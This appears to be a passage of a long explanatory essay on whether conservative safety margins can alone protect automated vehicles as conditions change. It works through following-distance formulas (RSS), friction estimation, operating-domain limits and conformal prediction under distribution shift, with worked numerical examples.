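# Can conservative safety margins be the only safeguard for autonomous systems when conditions change?

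## What is a safety margin, and what would it take to rely on one alone?

A safety margin is the distance, time or capacity that designers keep in reserve between normal operation and an accident. Engineers have built such reserves into bridges and boilers for well over a century. Automated vehicles (AVs), in which software does the driving, have them too, in the form of longer gaps, lower speeds and a rule to slow or stop when the software cannot interpret the scene. It is uncertain whether these margins are enough by themselves, because roads, weather and other drivers' behaviour change, and a few test vehicles can become a fleet of thousands.

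### From bridges to following distances

Structural engineers usually measure safety by the factor of safety, which is the load at which a part fails divided by the load it carries. A beam that fails at 20 tonnes and carries at most 10 has a factor of 2. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) distinguishes this ratio from a margin in the strict sense, which is a difference, or 10 tonnes for the same beam. Aviation uses margins, such as a minimum distance between aircraft.

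Suppose heavier lorries begin to cross and the beam now carries 16 tonnes. The factor drops to 1.25 and the margin to 4 tonnes, although the beam itself has not changed. A margin depends on both the system and its conditions, so a change in conditions can use it up even if the system stays the same.

The nearest equivalent on the road is the gap to the vehicle ahead. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell give the everyday example of the "Three Second Rule", by which a motorway driver stays at least three seconds behind the next car. This time gap is how long the following vehicle, at its current speed, needs to cover the space to the vehicle ahead. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), three seconds is 90 metres. An AV developer may instead compute the distance from assumed limits on braking, acceleration and response time, as Mobileye does in its Responsibility-Sensitive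 Safety rules, but the purpose is the same.

A speed cap also works as a margin, since it keeps a vehicle's stopping distance well below the range of its sensors. A rule to stop when unsure builds the margin into the vehicle's decisions, so the vehicle gives up some manoeuvres that would probably have gone well. A conservative policy is any control rule that picks the more cautious action in doubtful cases.

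### Operating limits, and the stop at the end of them

An autonomous vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. A robotaxi's ODD might be mapped city streets without snow, at speeds below 70 km/h. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* requires a developer to show that the vehicle drives safely inside those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a minimal risk condition.

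A minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop, that an autonomous vehicle enters when it cannot continue its trip. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary published by BSI, the British standards body, gives two examples. A vehicle with a minor sensor fault on a motorway may pull onto the hard shoulder, stop gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) may stop where it is.

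How safe the stop has to be is disputed. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticised the definition of a minimal risk condition in SAE J3016, which sets out the widely used levels of driving automation. If the condition is whatever state a given system can reach, no system can fail to reach it. For example, an AV that hits a deer and loses critical sensors might stop in a live lane because it cannot detect whether the path to the shoulder is clear. The Stanford proposal calls that stop the attainable condition, but judges the vehicle against the expected condition, a stop on the shoulder, which a working system could have reached with the same car on the same road. Regulators have left the matter fairly open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance for a UN regulation on automated driving, in which the possible end states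 range from stopping in lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

### Measuring how close a crash was

Waiting for crashes is a slow way to test whether a safety margin is adequate. Crashes are infrequent and random, as the Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model Overview* points out, and there are no crash data for a road or system that does not exist yet. Since the late 1960s, traffic engineers have therefore also counted conflicts, which are encounters where two road users would probably collide if neither took evasive action. *Surrogate Safety Measures from Traffic Simulation Models*, an agency-sponsored study, identified five measures of these encounters as the best. Two of them recur throughout research on AVs.

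Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or path. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a lorry travelling at 10, closes the gap at 10 metres per second, so its TTC is 3 seconds. Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a conflict point and the next arriving there. If a pedestrian clears a spot on a crossing and a car passes over it 1.5 seconds later, the PET is 1.5 seconds. For both measures, a lower value means a closer call. Both seem to track real danger. The transport consultancy Kittelson describes a comparison in Pennsylvania in which analysts reviewed 100 software-flagged events at each intersection and found that the confirmed conflicts correlated strongly with five years of crash data.

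A single measure can still be misleading. If two cars are nine metres apart and both travel at 30 metres per second, their time to collision (TTC) is undefined because the distance between them is not shrinking. But their time gap is only 0.3 seconds, so the following driver has almost no time to react if the leader brakes.

### What "conditions change" can mean

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was designed or trained on and those it now meets. For example, a camera system trained on dry, sunny streets may now face sleet. Leaving the ODD is the most obvious case, but a shift can also happen inside it. If a new type of electric scooter appears on streets the ODD has always included, no listed condition changes to prompt the vehicle to stop. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) add in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that even training data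 from the right source may contain no examples of rare situations. In those situations, the model's output reflects built-in assumptions that no evidence supports.

Sleet and scooters are changes in the environment. A developer can at least go out and record them, given time.

People also respond to the system itself. Hansson cites evidence that drivers of cars with better brakes drove faster or braked later, which cancelled part of the added safety. He doubts that anyone can assign meaningful probabilities to how people will react to a new and untested design. The people who react to an AV are mostly in other vehicles or on foot, and they may learn that it always yields.

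The number of systems can change too. The penetration rate is the share of vehicles in traffic that are automated, so 50 AVs among 1,000 vehicles on a motorway make a rate of 5 per cent. A fleet that is negligible nationally may still make up a large part of the evening traffic in one district. Human responses and fleet size are hard to test beforehand because, unlike the weather, they change as a result of deployment.

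### One principle among four

Safety engineering has always used other safeguards alongside margins. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the engineering literature and sorted them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain each category with familiar examples.

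Inherently safe design removes the hazard instead of controlling it, such as by building an airship without hydrogen. A separate track that pedestrians cannot enter would do the same for road vehicles. Safety reserves are the factors and margins described above. A fail-safe system stays harmless when it stops working. For example, a dead man's switch brakes a train when the driver lets go. Procedural safeguards lie outside the machine and include audits, training and posted warnings. Several of these appear in the first global regulation for fully automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, monitor and report performance after deployment, and fit each vehicle with a data recorder.

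The boundaries between categories are a matter of convention. Two of the four entries in Hansson's 2006 list were self-shutdown and multiple independent barriers, and the list mentioned operator training and maintenance only as further practices. A conservative driving policy also fits more than one category. The long gap it keeps is a safety reserve, and so is the level of doubt at which it stops, but the stop itself belongs under safe fail. Relying on caution alone therefore means relying on at most two of the four categories.

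Some machine-learning literature uses "margin" in a different sense. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the same four strategies to AVs and treats inherently safe AI as still far off. It describes the safety margin as the difference between a model's performance on its training data and its performance in the open world. Engineers want to shrink this shortfall, whereas a following gap is a reserve they want to keep.

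### The case for margins

Safety margins are appealing in large part because they are simple. Clausen and Cantwell note that the three-second rule needs one easily obtained number and leaves the driver's attention on the road. The rule still reflects a good deal of knowledge about reaction times and brakes, and a judgement about how much delay to accept for safety. A simple rule is also easy to check, because an inspector can compare the gap in a vehicle's log with the required gap without knowing anything about the vehicle's neural networks.

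Margins also work where probabilities are unavailable. In Hansson's example from materials testing, two standard statistical curves may fit a material's measured strengths equally well yet differ greatly at the extremes, where failures happen, and there is seldom enough data to choose between them. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic analysis and safety factors complement each other, and that safety factors are indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

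A safety margin also protects against mistakes. On the standard account that Hansson reports, a safety factor compensates for five sources of failure: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. The counterparts in driving are a car ahead that brakes harder than expected, worn tyres, a poor model of pedestrian behaviour, an event that no engineer imagined, and a programming error. Twenty spare metres help if any of these makes the vehicle brake late. A calculation, by contrast, can hardly include a correction for its own possible errors.

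Even on this favourable account, a safety margin can allow too much. Clausen and Cantwell construct a fictional case from toxicology, where regulators divide a dose that did not harm rats by a safety factor, often 10, to get a dose for humans. The rats tolerate 4 milligrams per kilogram, so a factor of 10 allows human doses under 0.4. But a statistical analysis of the same invented data cannot rule out harm above roughly 0.15, so the factor permits more than the evidence supports. Clausen and Cantwell also regard any verdict of "sufficiently safe" as provisional, because the exact form of such a rule is often a policy decision, an educated guess made when the science is incomplete but an answer is still needed.

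### What a sole safeguard has to do

A sole safeguard is a protection on which safety wholly depends. The *Titanic*'s hull came close to being one. Hansson recalls that it had sixteen compartments, of which four could flood without danger, and that the ship's owners therefore provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Everyone else depended on the hull's margin. The usual remedy is to add further layers of protection behind the margin, and the claim that caution suffices implies that an AV doesn't need them. Three things must hold for that claim to be true.

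**The margin must be large enough in every condition the vehicle meets**, not just on average or in the conditions its designers had in mind. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a way to build a margin into a learned model. Designers consider a range of possible differences between training and use, then choose the model whose largest shortfall from the best achievable performance is smallest across that range. The guarantee covers only that range. A margin is also specific to a type of failure. Structural engineers use one factor against bending out of shape and another against fatigue. Similarly, a long gap ahead doesn't protect against a car that runs a red light from the side.

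This requirement is harder to meet when many vehicles rely on the same margin. If a margin proves too small once in ten million kilometres, one vehicle that covers 50,000 kilometres a year would encounter such a case about once in 200 years, while a fleet of 10,000 such vehicles would encounter about fifty a year.

**The controller must always be able to keep the margin.** A beam has its spare strength even with nothing switched on, but a gap between vehicles lasts only while sensors measure it and software and brakes restore it. Another driver can take half of it by changing lanes. The rule to stop when unsure also works only if the software detects its own uncertainty. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that a common measure of a model's confidence, the distance of a case from the boundary between two classifications, means little in regions where training data are sparse. An AV most needs the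 rule to work in those regions. As the fleet grows, each vehicle also has to keep its margin while others adjust theirs.

**Keeping the margin must not create danger elsewhere.** The toxicologists' rule assumes that a smaller dose is never more harmful than a larger one, though Clausen and Cantwell mention that some researchers dispute this. Relying on caution similarly assumes that a slower vehicle or a longer gap never adds risk for anybody. That is plausible for a robot arm that halts inside a fenced cell, but a vehicle stopped on a motorway is an obstacle. The UN regulation addresses part of this problem with a provision on unreasonable disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a British proposal to clarify that ordinary interactions, such as joining from a ramp or waiting at an unprotected turn, do not breach this provision even though other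 road users have to adapt their speed.

A single AV that waits too long at a junction delays a few people. If one fault or power cut stops many AVs at once (a common-cause failure), each may be in its minimal risk condition while together they block an ambulance.

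## How is a safe following distance calculated, and when does it stop being safe?

The three-second rule sets the same time gap on dry asphalt and on ice. Mobileye's 2017 Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules calculate the gap instead. The RSS rule for following another car has a mathematical proof, which makes it easy to see which conditions the gap depends on and what happens when one changes.

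### The formula

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, define a safe gap by a worst case. The leading car brakes as hard as it can. The following car happens to be speeding up at that moment, and it keeps accelerating until its response time has passed. Then it brakes at no less than a set rate until it stops. The gap is safe if the two cars do not collide. The smallest such gap is

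d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or zero, if the result is negative.

The first term, vρ, is the distance the follower covers at its current speed v during the response time ρ. If it accelerates at rate a during that time, it covers a further ½aρ², the second term, and reaches a speed of v + aρ. The third term is the distance it needs to stop from that speed when braking at rate b. The last term is the leader's stopping distance from speed u at braking rate B, which is subtracted because the leader keeps moving forward while it brakes.

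*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) treats b as the weakest braking the follower might be capable of, while *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) treats it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. Hasuo quotes example values of 4 metres per second squared for b and 8 for B, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 2. At 25 metres per second, these give a gap of about 50 metres, or two seconds. If the follower can brake at 8, it could lose half its braking ability before the calculation became wrong. Under Koopman and colleagues' definition, there is no such reserve because b is already the limit.

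### What the proof covers

An RSS rule combines a condition that the car can check immediately (the gap is larger than d) with a response (brake at b, after a delay of at most ρ). Hasuo proves that if the condition holds when the response begins, no collision occurs before the follower has stopped. The proof works by finding when the cars are closest under the worst behaviour that the assumptions allow. If b is smaller than B, that happens either at the start or once the follower has stopped, so only those two moments need checking. A car that starts to brake whenever the gap shrinks to d therefore never hits its leader, provided both cars stay within the assumed limits.

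Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, confirmed this with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. They also proved that if the follower starts even slightly closer than d, some behaviour within the assumed limits ends in a crash. The formula therefore includes no extra margin, and any margin has to come from the values that engineers choose for ρ, a, b and B.

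The proof does not show that those values are true. Strauss and Mitsch left tyre friction out of their model of the cars' motion because, with friction, the equations would no longer have exact solutions. Whether the follower can brake at b on a particular road is a separate question, and the answer changes with the weather.

### A worked example

Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 0.3g in that time, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. It covers 12.9 metres and reaches 26.5 metres per second before it starts to brake. If it can brake at 0.6g, it needs another 59.5 metres to stop. A leader that brakes at 1g stops in 31.9 metres. The gap needed is 12.9 + 59.5 − 31.9, or 40.5 metres.

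Suppose the follower's braking falls to 0.3g, perhaps because its tyres are on wet leaves that the leader missed. Its braking distance doubles to 119.1 metres, and the gap needed rises to 100.1 metres. A follower that kept a gap of 40.5 metres has lost only half its kinetic energy when it reaches the stopped leader, and hits it at about 19 metres per second, or 67 km/h.

If instead the whole road is slippery and neither car can brake harder than 0.3g, the leader needs 106.2 metres to stop. The required gap is then only 25.7 metres, so the old gap of 40.5 metres is more than enough.

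| Follower's braking | Leader's braking | Gap needed | As a time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6g | 1g | 40.5 m | 1.6 s |
| 0.3g | 1g | 100.1 m | 4.0 s |
| 0.3g | 0.5g | 68.2 m | 2.7 s |
| 0.3g | 0.3g | 25.7 m | 1.0 s |
| 0.1g | 0.1g | 51.5 m | 2.1 s |

The safe following distance is the difference between two cars' stopping distances, so it becomes too short more easily when a change affects one car more than the other than when it affects both equally. If the leader can still brake at 1g, a gap of 40.5 metres is too short once the follower's braking falls below 0.6g. If both cars can brake equally hard, the same gap is sufficient until their braking falls below about 0.14g, which is roughly what sheer ice allows.

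"Shared" has to mean that the road limits both cars to about the same braking deceleration. If each car instead loses half of its original braking, the follower can brake at 0.3g and the leader at 0.5g, and the gap needed is 68.2 metres. This could easily happen to two cars with different tyres on the same snow.

The follower benefits from a shared change only if its software can detect that the change is shared. If the software detects that the follower's own grip has fallen to 0.3g but has no information about the leader's, it has to allow for the possibility that the leader is on good asphalt and keep 100.1 metres. The three-second rule gives 75 metres at this speed, which is too short in this case but enough for every other row of the table.

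### How two cars on one road come to differ

Koopman and colleagues give many reasons why cars that are close together may brake differently. The leader may brake in a cleared tyre track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. The follower's brakes may be hot, worn or wet from a puddle. The leader may have better brakes or tyres than the ones fitted at the factory. Few vehicles are designed to brake harder than 1g, but Koopman and colleagues doubt that this limit holds for every vehicle on public roads.

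The shape of the road also affects the safe distance. On a 10 per cent slope, gravity adds about 0.1g to braking uphill and subtracts about 0.1g downhill. If the surface allows 0.3g on the flat, a follower still driving down into a dip can brake at about 0.2g, while a leader already climbing the other side can brake at about 0.4g, twice as hard.

Curves leave less grip for braking, because the same tyres have to steer and brake. The friction coefficient is the largest braking force the tyres can transmit, as a share of the vehicle's weight. In a bend that requires 0.3g of sideways force, about 0.74g remains for braking on a dry road with a coefficient of 0.8, but only 0.26g on a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4. Halving the friction therefore cuts the braking available in the bend by almost two thirds.

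Koopman and colleagues show how much this matters by calculating the gap for 42 combinations of braking ranges, using the speeds and response time above. The gaps range from 1.4 to 727.2 metres. The longest is for a follower that may be able to brake at only 0.05g, behind a leader that can brake at more than 1g. The gaps behind such leaders are the same as those behind a car that stops instantly, presumably because "more than 1g" has no upper limit. An open-ended worst case requires a long gap even on good roads, where a follower that can itself brake at 1g needs 48.6 metres behind such a leader.

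### Assumptions that events can break

Even correct values help only while certain assumptions hold, and Koopman and colleagues list situations that break those assumptions. The leader may slide backwards on an icy hill, which the same-direction formula ignores, though a separate RSS rule for oncoming vehicles generally covers it. The leader may also stop faster than any brakes could manage, for example by hitting a freshly fallen boulder. The surface may change suddenly because of flash ice or spilled cargo. The follower's brakes may fade or fail. Another vehicle may cut in, or the leader may swerve aside and reveal a much slower car.

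Some of these events are very rare, but ice patches and wet brakes are not, and they are most dangerous when they appear after braking has begun. If the follower in the worked example detects its reduced grip while traffic is flowing normally, it can slow down rather than needing a much larger gap from the start. At 20 metres per second behind a leader still doing 25, it needs 56.8 metres instead of 100.1, and gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared would restore a safe gap in about six seconds. If the leader brakes hard within those six seconds, the follower may still hit it.

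The original formula also misses some collisions that happen while both cars are still moving. Suppose the leader can brake at 0.3g and the follower at 0.4g, with the other values unchanged. The follower's total stopping distance is then about 4 metres shorter than the leader's, so the formula gives a negative number and the required gap is zero. But the follower starts braking half a second late, after gaining speed. It closes in on the leader for another three seconds, until both are travelling at almost 15 metres per second. If it started less than 5.2 metres behind, it hits the leader before their speeds match, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the leader's.

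Koopman and colleagues found this omission by modelling the cars' positions throughout the manoeuvre, and they added a second calculation for followers with the better brakes. The proofs by Hasuo and by Strauss and Mitsch are correct, but both include the condition that b is smaller than B, so they do not apply to this case. A designer can make them apply by having the follower plan for weaker braking than it is capable of. With b set at just under 0.3g, the required gap is about 26 metres, roughly five times the true minimum.

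### The case for "reasonable" worst cases

A developer could try to avoid all these problems by using the largest gap everywhere. Koopman and colleagues reject that. A kilometre between cars might cover an icy hill, but they doubt that other road users would tolerate it on a warm summer day. They measure the cost as permissiveness, which is how freely a system can operate without breaking its safety constraints. (What long gaps do to traffic as a whole is a matter for a later section.)

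Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, makes the same argument about the car ahead. To guarantee that it would never hit that car, an AV would have to assume that every car can brake like a race car. Weast instead proposes "reasonable and foreseeable" limits, which developers and society can adjust to local driving habits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly want a driver to be ready for unexpected but reasonable events and to ignore completely unreasonable ones. If an unreasonable event happens anyway, another RSS rule requires the car to avoid the crash, for instance by changing lanes, if it can do so without causing a different one.

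This is a sensible way to assign blame. Hasuo explains that a vehicle that follows the RSS principles is not responsible for an accident, whether the cause is a reckless driver or, in his example, a comet that hits the car in front. But a blameless vehicle can still crash, so if the gap is the only safeguard, it matters how often the reasonable limits are exceeded, and the formula does not estimate that. Koopman and colleagues, who include Weast, write that calling limits worst cases when they hold only most of the time "simply buries the problem". The criticism is hardly hostile, since Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work.

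*Vision Zero*, by the inventors of RSS, describes what happens when the conditions for RSS fail. It is about driver assistance, where a human drives and the system brakes if the gap becomes unsafe. The paper excludes hardware faults, software bugs and perception errors from the guarantee, and supposes that such failures occur in one dangerous situation out of 100. It considers this rate a great success for an assistance system, because about 99 per cent of accidents would disappear, but very bad for an automated vehicle. With driver assistance, an attentive human prevents most dangerous situations from arising, so the margin only has to deal with the rest.

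### Dividing the operating domain

Koopman and colleagues propose replacing the single worst case with a separate one for each region of the operational design domain (ODD). Each region, which they call a micro-ODD, has its own limits on the quantities in the formula. A small region might cover flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, while a large one might cover all icy hills, because a car should be cautious there whatever the exact slope. Engineers calculate the worst case within each region, prove the rule for that region and test it on a real vehicle.

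The software switches between regions during a drive as its estimate of the conditions changes. In the worked example, switching from good to poor grip would raise the required gap from 40.5 to 100.1 metres. If the car is outside every defined region, it enters a defensive one, which usually means stopping.

The software can act on indirect evidence. If the temperature is near freezing and rain has fallen recently, it can select the region for scattered ice before any sensor detects ice, and slow down ahead of a bridge, where ice forms first. It can also use information from maps and other vehicles to adjust its estimate without treating that information as certain. The scheme also allows a gradual rollout. A new AV might start by driving below 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions, and developers could add faster regions as they validate them.

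This allows a much shorter gap on a dry road, because the car no longer has to keep the distance an icy one would require. The uncertainty remains, but it is now about whether the car is in the region its software has selected. If the software selects good grip when the following car can brake at only 0.3g, that car still hits the one ahead at 67 km/h, even though every proof remains valid. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may look like moving the uncertainty around, but they argue that a clear boundary between what engineers have proved and what the car has to estimate is easier to work with. They leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work, so the switching, which most needs a guarantee, does not yet have one.

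### Can the car tell how much grip it has?

Separate regions are useful only if the car can tell them apart, and friction is hard to observe. Ojala (2026) explains in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that a vehicle's sensors can generally detect the available friction only when the tyres are close to their limit. Gentle braking produces much the same readings on a good road as on a mediocre one. A conservative policy therefore makes the problem worse, because the more smoothly an AV drives, the less it learns about how hard it could brake. Koopman and colleagues suggest that the car might test its brakes occasionally, though they acknowledge that more work is needed to determine the right amount of testing.

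Ojala compared methods of estimating friction in a simulation with abrupt changes of surface. Methods that work during the drive had average errors between 0.10 and 0.29. A method that processes the recorded data afterwards reduced the error to 0.05, and connected vehicles could share its results as a map with vehicles behind them. Ojala expects less accurate results from ordinary driving, because the simulated car accelerated, braked and steered sharply to bring its tyres to the limit of their grip. A map may also not help much against flash ice, because it describes the road as it was when an earlier vehicle passed.

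A car that overestimates its braking by 0.1g follows too closely, and the shortfall is greatest on slippery roads, where the margin matters most. On a dry road, assuming 0.9g when the true value is 0.8g makes the gap about 5 metres too short. Assuming 0.4g when the true value is 0.3g makes it 30 metres too short, because stopping distance rises more steeply as grip falls. An error of 0.1 can also put the friction estimate in the range for a different road surface. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) gives typical friction coefficients of 0.7 to 0.9 for dry roads, 0.4 to 0.7 for wet ones and 0.2 to 0.4 for icy ones. Its controller updates a probability estimate of friction while driving, which is better than relying on a single number, but the experiments treat friction as unknown and fixed, so they don't test a sudden change.

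A car can use a camera to assess the road surface before its wheels reach it. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained on images and text to label the view ahead every two seconds by surface (dry, wet or snowy), weather, time of day and lighting. A table converts the surface label into a friction coefficient of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2, which limits b in the RSS formula. Poor visibility adds to the following distance.

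In a driving simulator test, a lead car braked hard to a stop on dry, wet and snowy roads. An adaptive controller succeeded in all 54 runs. The same type of controller with its settings fixed for a dry, clear road succeeded in 81.5 per cent of runs overall and in half of those on snow. Most of the failures occurred because the car braked and steered harder than the surface allowed and left its lane. The gap was usually long enough, even on snow. More following distance would not have prevented these failures, so a friction estimate has to govern speed and steering as well as the gap.

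These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulation with only three road surfaces. The model classified the surface correctly in 84 per cent of test images before tuning and 99 per cent after, and the tuning and test images came from the same simulator. Images of real streets would differ from those used for tuning (a distribution shift). The model also has no label for black ice, which can look like a wet or even a dry road to a camera.

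A follower may leave too little distance if it overestimates its own braking or underestimates the leader's, so a cautious estimate of the leader's grip must err on the high side. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) simulated vehicles driving in a platoon at 60 to 80 km/h. The baseline always assumed that the leader had the highest plausible friction, 1.1. The alternative estimated the leader's actual friction and added a margin large enough to keep the chance of an underestimate below one in 100,000 with a supervising driver, or one in a million without one.

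With a response time of 0.1 seconds, the average gap fell by about 29 per cent, from 14.7 to 10.4 metres. With a response time of 0.8 seconds, it fell by about 13 per cent. When the estimate was too imprecise, the extra caution required cancelled the benefit and the gap returned to its worst-case length. A margin should widen like this when information is poor, but that depends on the software correctly measuring how imprecise its estimate is.

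Other researchers infer the limits from how people drive. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts the movements of other vehicles, estimates RSS braking and acceleration limits from those vehicles' recent trajectories, partly to avoid excessive caution. This makes sense for forecasting, but it would be a risky way to set a safety gap, because a driver who has braked gently for the past minute has not shown how hard the car can brake.

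### The same calculation in a robot cell

Industrial robots rely on a similar margin under much easier conditions. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work near people, describes a protective separation distance, and the robot must stop if a person comes closer than that. The 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2 incorporates the specification's material. The distance is the sum of how far the person could walk while the robot reacts and stops, how far the robot moves in that time, and allowances for reach and for errors in measuring both positions. The calculation usually assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second.

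Suppose a robot arm moves towards a worker at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. The worker could cover 0.8 metres in that half-second and the arm about 0.3, so the safe distance is 1.1 metres plus the allowances. This calculation subtracts nothing for what the worker might do to avoid contact. The car-following formula subtracts the leader's stopping distance, so the gap can be too short if the leader brakes harder than expected. The robot calculation has no equivalent of that error, but the distance could still be too short if the worker runs.

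The other quantities are also easier to keep within limits in a factory. The arm is bolted to the floor, so its stopping distance depends on its speed, load and position, which the operator can measure in advance. Rain does not change it. The employer decides who may enter the area and can put up a fence. An extra metre of separation takes up some floor space and causes a few interruptions. Once the arm has stopped, it is usually harmless unless it has trapped someone or is holding a load that could fall. An AV developer can't control road conditions or choose who uses the road, and the vehicle has to estimate while driving much of what a factory can measure beforehand.

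## Can a margin estimated from data keep its guarantee when the data change?

To use the worst-case RSS formula, engineers must choose limits on how hard other drivers will brake or accelerate. A developer can instead record how wrong the vehicle's predictions have been and make the margin large enough to cover nearly all of those errors. This method also gives a probability that the margin will fail, which the RSS formula does not. That probability applies to the conditions in which the developer recorded the errors, and it can be badly wrong in others.

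### A margin from a bell curve

Suppose an AV predicts how far a cyclist will be from its path in two seconds, and the developer compares thousands of these predictions with what the cyclists did. The errors average zero and have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 0.5 metres. If they follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, only 1 error in 1,000 puts the cyclist more than 3.09 standard deviations closer to the path than predicted. A margin of 3.09 × 0.5, or about 1.55 metres, would therefore fail about once in 1,000 predictions.

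On a gusty day cyclists swerve more, and the standard deviation of the errors rises from 0.5 to 0.8 metres. The same margin now covers only 1.93 standard deviations (3.09 × 0.5 / 0.8), and about 27 errors in 1,000 exceed it. A 60 per cent increase in spread has made failures about 27 times as frequent. Restoring the original rate would take a margin of 2.47 metres.

The same change causes a larger proportional error in the failure rate when the target is stricter. A margin for one failure in a million would be 2.38 metres, and on the gusty day it would fail about 1,500 times as often as intended, though it would still be the safer of the two margins.

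### Counting errors instead of assuming a curve

This calculation assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that their spread stays the same. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and others developed in the early 2000s, removes the first assumption. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes its simplest version. The developer trains the predictor, runs it on encounters that were not used in training, and sorts the calibration errors from smallest to largest. With n errors and a target failure rate of α, the margin is the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

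With 999 calibration errors and a target miss rate of 10 per cent, the margin is the 900th smallest error. If the next error arises in the same way as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 90 per cent chance of falling within the margin. This probability, called coverage, holds for any predictor and any distribution of errors. For a target miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the margin is the largest of the 999 errors. With fewer errors, no finite margin has this guarantee, because the required rank is greater than the number of errors.

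The second assumption remains, in a form called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains it informally as meaning that every order of the data is equally likely. If someone shuffled the new encounter in with the old ones, nobody could do better than chance at picking it out. An encounter on the first icy morning of winter is not exchangeable with calibration data from the summer.

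A change in the mix of familiar conditions can break the guarantee, because coverage is an average over all encounters. If nine-tenths of the calibration encounters happened in daylight, a 90 per cent margin might cover 94 per cent of cases by day and 54 per cent at night. If the operator then changes the schedule so that half the encounters happen at night, coverage drops to 74 per cent, even though traffic in each period is the same as before and the vehicle has stayed within its operational design domain (ODD).

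### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber and colleagues calculate a limit on the damage. Their coverage gap is the target coverage minus the actual coverage, and it satisfies

coverage gap ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Each w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the developer gives to a past encounter. In ordinary conformal prediction, all the weights equal 1. Each d measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset would change if the new encounter swapped places with that past one. If the encounters are independent, d is at most 2t − t², where t is the total variation distance between the old encounter's distribution and the new one's. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

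For the cyclists on calm and gusty days, t is about 0.22 and the gap could be as large as 40 percentage points. A 90 per cent margin would then guarantee only 50 per cent coverage. If the errors are normal, actual coverage would be about 70 per cent, so the bound overstates the gap here.

The bound gives little assurance for strict margins. If one encounter in 100 involves something missing from the calibration data, such as the new electric scooters, t can be 0.01 and the gap about 2 percentage points. A margin meant to fail once in 1,000 predictions could then fail 21 times. To keep the gap below 1 in 1,000, t must stay below about 0.0005, and a developer would struggle to verify that real traffic has changed so little.

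The developer can reduce the gap by giving more weight to recent encounters, which are probably more like the next one. Barber and colleagues tried this on records of Australian electricity use. Coverage under ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the 90 per cent target for a long stretch, while coverage under the weighted version stayed close to it. Weighting also shrinks the effective sample. If each encounter gets 1 per cent less weight than the one after it, the entire past counts as only about 99 encounters, and no finite margin can then guarantee fewer than one failure in 100.

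### Correcting the margin after each miss

Choosing weights in advance requires some idea of how fast conditions change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the margin according to its recent record. After each prediction, the software updates the failure rate it uses to set the next margin:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target failure rate, and errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the margin adjusts, and Gibbs and Candès use 0.005. With a 10 per cent target, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises αₜ by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, the ratio that a 10 per cent failure rate produces.

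The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. Over T predictions, the average failure rate differs from the target by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT), where α₁ is the starting value. With the values above, this is 181/T. After 18,100 predictions, or about five hours at one per second, the average is certain to be within one percentage point of the target. For the first three minutes, the formula guarantees nothing because 181/T is above 1. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) accordingly calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one.

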